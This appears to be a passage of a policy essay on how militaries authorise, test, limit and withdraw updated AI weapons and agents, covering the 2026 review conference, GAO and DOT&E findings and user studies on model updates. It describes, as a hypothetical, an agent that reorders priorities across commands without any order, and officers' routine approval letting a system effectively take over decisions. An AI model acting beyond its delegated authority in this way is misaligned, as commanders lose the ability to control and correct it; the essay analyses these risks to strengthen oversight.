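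The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026, after five days. States agreed to spend two more years developing new rules. Most states favoured binding rules, but Russia's opposition weakened the result, according to the Reuters report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays a Swiss broadcaster, lists the United States as another opponent of binding rules. Some delegations objected to a mandate to "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

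The experts will recommend a legal form for the instrument, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to an immediate mandate to negotiate one. Anews quotes the ICRC's reminder that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier.

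The decision leaves the current rules for updated weapons in place. Article 36 and the general laws of war still apply, and each government decides how to apply them. The two-year timetable covers only developing a text. States that want a treaty would then have to agree on it and ratify it. Two of the states that resisted even the word "negotiate" have large autonomous weapons programmes.

### The rules in practice

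In October 2026, GAO published a rare survey of how American programmes follow their own guidance. It asked ten officials about ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, and six had identified risks with using their project in operations.

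An official not knowing about monitoring doesn't mean there will be none, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that some projects were at an early stage. Most had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets. GAO did not choose the ten projects at random from the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Even if it had, three in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent.

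The answers are still worrying, because monitoring is the only protection against undeclared changes. Czyz also pointed out that the tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but it often does not cover surveillance and planning tools. An official who fails to monitor such a tool might therefore be ignoring good advice without breaking a rule.

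The office that is supposed to spread the advice had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A council for sharing experience did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that gap. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the responsible AI plan, so the unfinished tasks weaken a binding rule as well as a voluntary one.

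The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the office's staffing, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. But KJZZ quotes GAO's finding that it "is unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing".

DOT&E has lost far more. Its staff fell from 126 to 30, so the 173 programmes on its 2025 oversight list went from an average of 1.4 per employee to nearly six. This directly affects the rules for changed weapons, because the directive makes DOT&E responsible for the standards for testing changes after the initial operational tests and for deciding which new operating states need tailored tests. The directive's wording is the same as before the cuts, but fewer people are left to notice when a test is needed and order it.

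The Pentagon has also withdrawn the office's reports from public view. Secrecy can be justified, since a report on a weapon's weaknesses would help an enemy. But without such reports, outsiders have only a service's own account of its updates. It was a DOT&E report, for example, that recorded how little data existed to judge the Aegis baselines.

### The case for speed

Under a January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon aims to build "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", as quoted by KJZZ, and to put new AI models into use within 30 days of their public release. This is the Pentagon's fastest timetable, and many of the models covered are generative, a kind of AI that its testing manual excludes.

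Thirty days is enough time for some useful tests. Suppose each trial of an agent is a complete four-hour watch. One simulator running day and night could finish 180 watches in that time, and if the agent made no serious mistake, the rule of three would support a failure rate below about 1.7 per cent. Ten simulators would lower that limit to about 0.17 per cent. Both figures assume testing takes up the whole month, which would leave no time to install the model, train its users or fix any problems the tests revealed.

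The argument for the target is that delay is dangerous too. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than using AI whose behaviour does not perfectly match its users' intentions. The Pentagon similarly justified the cuts at DOT&E by saying they removed redundant work that slowed weapons delivery. Experience in Ukraine supports this argument. If an enemy can ruin a shell's accuracy in six weeks, a fix that takes three months to review will be out of date by the time it is approved.

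A check is worth doing if it prevents more failures than the delay causes. Suppose decoys cause ten failed patrols a week and an update would reduce this to four, so a week's delay leads to six extra failures. Suppose also that one update in five is bad and causes 30 additional failures before the army withdraws it, an average of six per update. If the check takes a week and catches every bad update, the expected number of failures is the same with or without it. The army should release sooner if there are more decoys and wait if updates are less reliable.

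This calculation treats all failures as alike, which is reasonable for wasted patrols but not for unlawful attacks. An army is not permitted to accept a weapon that cannot tell ambulances from trucks just because its crews will waste less time. The need for speed is therefore a reason to do legal checks faster and to settle in advance which updates do not need them, but it does not justify skipping them when an update changes what a weapon attacks.

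Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. GAO similarly links responsible practices to faster adoption. They are right about much of the work, since sealed test sets, version records and agreed limits for rollback let a force update its weapons quickly and find its mistakes early. But an independent tester who can refuse a release does slow updates, and the Pentagon decided to have fewer such testers when it cut its test office.

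## Command: authorising, limiting and withdrawing a system that changes

With fewer independent testers checking updates, commanders have to judge more of them on their own. Few commanders can read a training log, and none has time to do so during an operation. A brigade commander with 40 scout vehicles needs a short answer at each decision, from somebody in a position to know:

| Decision | What she needs to know | Who can tell her | What can go wrong otherwise |
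|---|---|---|---|
| Authorising use | Which version each vehicle carries, and which version passed the tests | The vehicles and the testers | She authorises a version that nobody has tested |
| Setting limits | Which conditions the tests covered | Independent testers | Her limits fit an older version |
| Preparing crews | Where the new version fails and the old one did not | The depot | Crews trust it in the wrong places |
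| Supervising | What the system has changed by itself, and what officers have refused | Software logs and watch officers | Approval becomes routine |
| Accepting or refusing a change | What gets better, what gets worse and what waiting costs | The depot and independent testers | She accepts a loss she would not have chosen |
| Withdrawing the system | Which vehicles have the fault, and what they can use instead | The vehicles and the depot | She withdraws too many vehicles, or too few |
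| Accounting for results | The version, settings and memory at the time | Onboard recorders | An inquiry blames the wrong people |

### Authorising use and setting limits

Suppose the depot has just issued version 15 of the scout recogniser. The commander needs each vehicle to report which version it has installed, because the depot can confirm only what it sent. If 36 vehicles report version 15 and four have missed the update, she can send the 36 on a night patrol and keep the other four for tasks that version 14 passed.

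The commander's order should name the version, because an order that authorises "the recogniser" also covers every later update. An agent that keeps notes can change while its version number stays the same, so the order should also list the tools the agent may use and set a deadline for engineers to compare it with its frozen copy.

The commander's limits on the system's use depend on which conditions the tests covered. The recogniser might pass a test of 250 cases, of which only 12 were in woodland. Even if it got all 12 right, this would show only that its failure rate in woodland is below about 22 per cent. The commander could keep the vehicles out of the woods, or tell crews to search woodland by eye.

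Limits on a system's use can go out of date when the system changes. Suppose a commander banned use in snow because version 14 mistook snowdrifts for vehicles. If version 15 fixes this and nobody lifts the ban, her crews go without help the system could give them in snow. Her staff can avoid this by recording each limit with its reason and the version that prompted it, then reviewing the list whenever a new version arrives.

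### When a better model makes a worse team

Crews learn where a recogniser fails. A crew that knows version 15 mistakes warm decoys for real targets will check any lone target in a field closely, and may rely on the recogniser in villages. If version 16 no longer makes that mistake but misses trucks parked beside buildings, the crew will keep checking the fields and drive past the trucks.

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea that an update can be compatible or incompatible with what users have learned. A fully compatible update makes no mistakes on cases that the old version got right. A workshop version of the paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes an experiment on this.

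Online workers played a game in which they decided whether to label each of 150 objects as defective, with recommendations from an AI helper called Marvin. Accepting a correct recommendation earned a worker 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost her 16 cents. She could instead have the computer work out the right answer, which earned nothing. The correct labels were random, so workers couldn't get better at the task itself. They could only learn when to trust Marvin, for instance by noticing that it was always wrong about blue squares.

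Marvin began with an accuracy of 80 per cent, so a worker who accepted everything would break even. After 75 objects, an update raised this to 85 per cent. For some workers, the new Marvin made no new errors. It might fail only on small blue squares, for example, instead of all blue squares. These workers did better than they would have without an update. For others, the new Marvin failed on objects it used to get right. They did worse than workers who kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

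The payments show how large the effect could be. Suppose a worker knows exactly which 20 objects in every 100 Marvin gets wrong, and she accepts its advice on the other 80. In the worst case, all 15 of the new version's errors fall among those 80:

| Version | Marvin's accuracy | Advice she accepts | Wrong advice she accepts | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
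| New, compatible | 85% | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New, incompatible (worst case) | 85% | 80 | 15 | $0.20 |

Her earnings can rise to $3.40 with the compatible version once she learns which five extra recommendations she can trust, but with the incompatible one she loses almost everything until she notices the new errors.

Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility in ordinary retraining, as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the worst case above, that share is 65 out of 80, or 81 per cent. They trained two types of model to predict each of three outcomes (reoffending, death in hospital and unpaid loans), first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. All six models improved, but their compatibility scores were only 40 to 76 per cent.

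They propose adding an extra penalty in training for each new error on a case that the old model got right. They found that developers could often gain some compatibility this way with little loss of accuracy, though high compatibility meant losing more. The depot could use the same penalty and warn crews about the new errors that remain. If it has run both versions on the same 250 cases and the versions disagree on 25, it already has a list of the cases, perhaps a dozen, that only the old version got right.

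Workers in the game saw the result of each choice immediately. Scout crews may never find out about a truck they missed, so they would probably take longer to adjust.

### Would crews notice?

In Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), *What Lies Beneath*, 252 people used face recognition to identify portraits from the American Civil War. Each did eight searches. Each search used either a 2017 model or a better one from 2021, chosen at random, and participants were not told which. After every search but the first, they had to say whether the model had changed. They were right 48.87 per cent of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. When the model had stayed the same, they recognised this only 38 per cent of the time.

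A commander therefore can't rely on crews to detect a silent update. She should also be careful with reports that the recogniser "feels different". Her staff can check these by comparing the hash of the installed file with the approved hash.

Participants found 62.64 per cent of the correct matches on their screens with the newer model and 56.05 per cent with the older one. The precision of their identifications hardly differed. Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement minimal, but their measure excludes correct matches that the model never displayed. In a separate benchmark, the older model found 54 per cent of correct matches and the newer one 76 per cent. If those rates held in the experiment, participants and model together found about 30 per cent of all correct matches with the older version and 48 per cent with the newer one.

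This does not contradict the result with Marvin, because the models alternated too often for anyone to form expectations that an update could violate.

In a follow-up, ten regular users of a photo-identification site compared both models on 100 photographs. They preferred the new model for 54, the old one for 27 and a combination for 19. They also formed conflicting theories about how the models worked. One thought the old model was slower because it returned more results, although both took the same time. Crews who get no explanation of an update will probably form their own theories too.

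### A notice of a change

A commander deciding whether to accept version 16 might receive this notice:

| Scout recogniser | Version 16 to replace version 15 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Accept, refuse or limit by 18:00 tomorrow. If you do not reply, your vehicles keep version 15. |
| Reason | Crews are losing time to decoys with stoves inside. |
| Better | False alerts on decoys: 5 in 50, down from 40. Enemy vehicles away from buildings: finds 143 of 160, up from 133. |
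| Worse | Trucks parked beside buildings: finds 9 of 20, down from 17. |
| Same | Ambulances and friendly vehicles: no false alerts in 20 cases. |
| Not tested | Snow. Woodland at night. |
| Advice | Accept for open country. In villages, crews should search beside buildings by eye. |
| Your vehicles | 37 can install it tonight. Vehicles 7, 12 and 31 are out of contact and will keep version 15. |
| Going back | Ten minutes per vehicle. No radio link needed. |
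| Approval ends | In 21 days, or when the enemy uses a new type of decoy. |
| Contacts | Depot release officer, independent test officer, duty engineer. |

The notice leaves out overall accuracy, which rises from 72 to 87 per cent in these tests. A commander who saw only that figure would have no reason to worry about villages. The notice gives the number of cases behind each result, because no false alerts in 20 cases shows only that the rate is below about 14 per cent. The commander may want more tests on ambulances before accepting.

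The rule for what happens without a reply also matters, because a busy commander may not answer in time. Keeping the old version is a sensible default, but if that version has a fault that endangers its crews, the notice should make the new version the default.

The notice could come with short video clips, and the choice of clips can affect her decision. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this with 280 people and a simulated agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves and the software then updated the agent. Most participants could compare the old and new versions side by side and choose which to keep. Some saw the two versions on the board where they had just made corrections, and others on the board where the versions' scores differed most.

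When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the familiar board made the right choice 42.0 per cent of the time, compared with 72.7 per cent for those who saw the board with the largest difference. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen, so commanders' satisfaction with a briefing would not show whether it had helped them.

Clips of decoys would correspond to the familiar board, because decoys prompted the update. The commander should also see version 16 miss a truck beside a building. The experiment used a simple game and people with no special expertise, so the size of the effect may not carry over. And the depot can show only the differences its tests have found.

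### Priorities that nobody ordered

Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that reorders priorities across several levels of command without waiting for an order. Such an agent exercises control that no commander decided to hand over. Each change it makes creates new tasks at lower levels. If every headquarters directs three others, one change at the top reaches 27 units three levels below. By the time a commander notices, reversing the change may do more harm than leaving it in place.

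She therefore needs to see the current order of priorities, what prompted the latest change and which reports the agent relied on. The software around the agent can log all three. She can also decide beforehand what the agent may reorder. For example, it might be free to move drones between quiet sectors but need an officer's approval to take them away from the main attack.

### When approval becomes routine

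Requiring approval only helps if officers consider what they approve. Richard and colleagues' agent for moving units around a theatre proposes new tasks whenever a unit's status changes. The number of proposals depends on the agent's speed, not on how many officers are on watch. An officer who gets 20 proposals an hour has three minutes for each, but at 120 an hour she has 30 seconds. The rate is likely to be highest when the fighting is most intense.

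Richard and colleagues cite research in which more automation improved routine performance but made it harder for people to recover when the automation failed. When people supervised several systems remotely, the time they had to intervene often mattered more than their experience. A commander can give her officers more time by limiting the rate of proposals or assigning more people to check them.

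The approval rate is a poor measure of how well this is working, because it rises both when the agent improves and when officers stop checking. Richard and colleagues therefore consider it essential to measure refusals and record the reasons for them.

Suppose officers approve 98 of 100 proposals and are right to refuse the other two. The agent may have made only two bad proposals, or it may have made ten and the officers missed eight. An exercise can help to estimate how many they missed. If trainers plant 20 bad proposals and the officers refuse eight, they catch about 40 per cent. At that rate, two refusals on a real watch imply that the agent made about five bad proposals and the officers approved three of them.

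Twenty planted proposals are too few for a precise answer. The true catch rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 64 per cent, so the number of bad proposals could be from about three to ten. Officers are also likely to be more alert in an exercise than on an ordinary night watch, which would make the estimated number of bad proposals too low.

The reasons officers give for refusing proposals can reveal a problem even when the number of refusals stays the same. Suppose officers refuse 12 proposals in the week before an update and 12 in the week after, but give "bridge down" as the reason once before and nine times after. The new version may have lost access to road reports. Reasons also help staff find refusals that were mistakes, which call for better training of officers rather than a repair to the agent.

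Recording a reason for a refusal has to be quick, because if officers have to write a paragraph each time, approving will soon seem easier. They could choose from a short list, with space to add a comment.

### What the Pentagon says about human direction

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how US forces choose targets. It has not released the text, but Bloomberg reviewed it and NDTV carried the report. The doctrine describes humans as initiating actions now, and envisages a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It suggests that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines without supplying them.

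If a human has to initiate an action, a distracted officer delays it, but if the AI initiates and the human monitors, the action goes ahead while she is distracted. Routine approval reduces this difference. Richard and colleagues argue that when officers approve almost everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision, and this could happen under current practice without any change in doctrine.

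At the launch of Agent Network in June 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the agents would give commanders better information faster while "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Another official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both officials were describing the Pentagon's present approach, while the doctrine's AI chapter is about the future, so their statements don't necessarily conflict with it.

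None of these statements settles who may change an agent in service, or what a commander must know about the change. But the doctrine holds commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" in their area, whatever automated tools they use. A commander could therefore be held responsible for priorities that an agent reordered without her knowledge.

### Who should approve a change?

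The change authority could sit in a central programme office, with the theatre commander or in the unit that uses the system:

| | Programme office | Theatre commander | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slowest, because requests from every theatre join one queue | Faster, if her staff include engineers | Fastest |
| Consistency | One version everywhere | One version per theatre | Possibly a different version in every unit |
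| Expertise | Engineers, testers and training data | Knowledge of the enemy and the mission | Daily experience of the system's failures |
| Accountability | A named official, who is far from the danger | The officer who also answers for the mission | The people at risk, who may not know what they have accepted |

Speed is the best argument for letting units decide. A crew that meets a new decoy in the morning could raise its alert threshold by noon, while a request to a distant office might take weeks. But a unit cannot run 250 sealed tests, and its fix may cause a failure it has no way to find.

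The need for consistency is a reason to let the programme office, rather than individual units, choose software versions. Suppose a scout vehicle has six software components, each with an old and a new version. If units could choose the version of each component, there would be 64 possible combinations, of which the office might have tested two. A unit using any of the other 62 would be assuming that the components work together.

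The programme office is also best able to judge whether a retrained model is sound, but it is poorly placed to judge whether the change suits a particular mission. Version 16 is a good trade-off for a brigade in open country but a bad one for a brigade about to clear villages. To know which applied, the office would have to ask the commander, who might not want to reveal her plan.

It therefore makes sense to divide the authority. The programme office would decide which versions are fit for release, and the theatre commander would choose among them and decide when to install them. Units could adjust settings within tested ranges. Any commander could stop using a version without asking permission, because stopping a scout recogniser usually does less harm than a faulty update. That freedom to stop would not suit a ship's air defences, where switching off may be the most dangerous choice.

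The one serious problem with this division is that, in an emergency, the commander may need a change that the programme office has not released. She should be able to authorise it for a few days, for named vehicles and with a warning to their crews, while the office tests it. Without such a rule, units will probably make the change anyway and keep it out of the records.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

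The Pentagon's recent reorganisation suggests more central control and could change who holds this authority. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a manager, with a direct reporting line, for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters.

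Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November on the command's mission and timetable. The command is supposed to build and sustain unmanned systems with the armed services and industry, and to "operationalize adaptation". Officials want it to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027.

The mission and milestones that Vincent reports do not assign the authority to approve changes to fielded systems. The command could still receive it, since Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". Officials planned to discuss its proposed powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress does not act, the defense secretary can delegate whatever authority he already has, according to the memo. A command responsible for adaptation could reasonably expect to approve updates, but the services and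 their programme offices may resist giving up that role. Whoever drafts the command's powers should settle who approves updates before the first one, because a disagreement at that point would delay a fix.

### Allies with different versions

No national programme office can order an ally to install an update. If American scout vehicles have version 16 and British ones still have version 15, a British crew may report a truck beside a barn just after an American crew has driven past without reporting it. A headquarters that doesn't know about the two versions might dismiss the British report as a false alarm. If every report is labelled with the software version that produced it, staff can see that the British report came from version 15, which is more reliable near buildings.

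Using different versions of a system can also be an advantage, because identical versions tend to fail together. A decoy that fools version 16 may not fool version 15, so two forces using different versions are harder to deceive together, but only if they share their reports and know how the versions differ.

In Richard and colleagues' coalition scenario, agents from several allied countries feed a shared agent, and each national agent follows its own country's rules for using force and handling secrets. When another country's agent joins, it changes who exchanges information with whom, even though no national authority has decided on the change. As the shared agent combines more national reports, it becomes harder to establish which country is answerable for a mistake.

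Allies could agree to send each other change notices even if they keep their models secret. They could also run a common set of test cases and share the results. Each government would still decide which version its own forces use and what that version may do, but the coalition commander would know which differences to plan for.

### Suppliers who can change or restrict a model

A commander who controls every change within her own forces may still depend on the model's supplier. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can replace it without anyone touching a vehicle. The supplier might also make it refuse certain requests, or stop supporting the version that passed the army's tests. An army that holds the model's weights on its own computers can keep using that version, though the supplier may no longer fix it.

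Suppliers can make this easier by keeping old versions available. The photo site in Mohanty and colleagues' follow-up could let users switch between models because Microsoft offered both its 2017 and 2021 versions. A military contract could require 60 days' notice of any change, continued access to the old version and a list of requests the model will refuse. Staff could also ask the model the same 100 questions every day. A sudden change in its answers would be a reason to ask the supplier what had happened, though so few questions might not reveal a small change.

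In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company, disagreed over how far a supplier may restrict military use of its technology. Anthropic provides AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations against Iran. According to NDTV, the company insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon says humans remain in charge of every decision, but its new doctrine leaves room for complete autonomy in future. The reported disagreement was about permitted uses, not a change to a model already in service.

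A developer may know better than its customer where a model fails, and it can reasonably refuse to supply the model for a task it considers unsafe. An army can reasonably reply that a government answers for the use of force, and that commanders cannot make plans that rely on a tool a company might restrict halfway through an operation. Agreeing on permitted uses before fielding would partly address both concerns. Either side could still change its mind later, so a commander needs to know how her units would manage without the model.

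### Withdrawing the system

Suppose crews with version 16 have missed several trucks in villages, and one patrol has driven into an ambush. The commander could stop all use of the recogniser, return to version 15 or keep version 16 out of villages. To choose, she needs to know which vehicles have version 16, which still have version 15's weights on board and where each is going next. If she knows only how many vehicles in the brigade have version 16, she may have to stop all use of the recogniser, even in open country, where version 16 works well.

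An order to withdraw a version takes time to reach every vehicle. Suppose each of the 37 vehicles with version 16 has a 90 per cent chance of receiving each hourly broadcast. If the attempts are independent, there is a 96 per cent chance that all 37 have the order after three broadcasts. But the attempts may not be independent, because a vehicle parked behind a hill could miss all three. Staff should therefore list the vehicles that have confirmed the order and treat the rest as still running version 16.

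The army could also give each version a time limit, so that a vehicle returns to the previous version if it receives no messages for 24 hours. This would work for the vehicle behind the hill, but an enemy could jam the radio to bring back a version they already know how to fool.

Agents are harder to withdraw because they act on one another's information. Richard and colleagues point out that when staff revoke information an agent has stored, damage can accumulate before every copy acknowledges the change. The commander should therefore suspend actions that depend on that information until every copy has acknowledged the change.

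Crews also need to be able to work without the recogniser. If they have not searched by eye for a year, withdrawing it may expose them to more danger than leaving it in use with its fault. Regular drills would preserve the skill, and the commander's information should include the date of the last drill as well as the version numbers.

### Accounting for results

An inquiry into the ambush would have to establish what the vehicle was running and what its crew knew. The answers could lead in quite different directions:

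| What the records show | Where the inquiry should look next |
|---|---|
| Version 16, and the crew knew about buildings | The crew's search, and whether the advice was practical under fire |
| Version 16, but the warning never reached the crew | The staff who should have passed it on |
| Version 16, and the notice did not mention buildings | The depot's tests |
| Version 15, although the brigade's list said 16 | Installation and record-keeping |
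| An alert threshold outside the tested range | Who changed it, and why |

Without these records, the inquiry would probably blame the crew, because their decisions are the easiest to see. If the commander accepted version 16 for a patrol through villages after reading the notice, she took a known risk. That may have been reasonable if decoys were causing even more losses, but the inquiry can judge this only if her staff kept the notice and recorded her reasons.

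Vehicles should save their records automatically and send a short copy to headquarters, since an ambush may destroy the original. If a model runs on a supplier's computers, the army also needs the supplier to keep every version the army has used. Otherwise, the supplier may have replaced the version involved by the time investigators want to test it on the pictures from that village.
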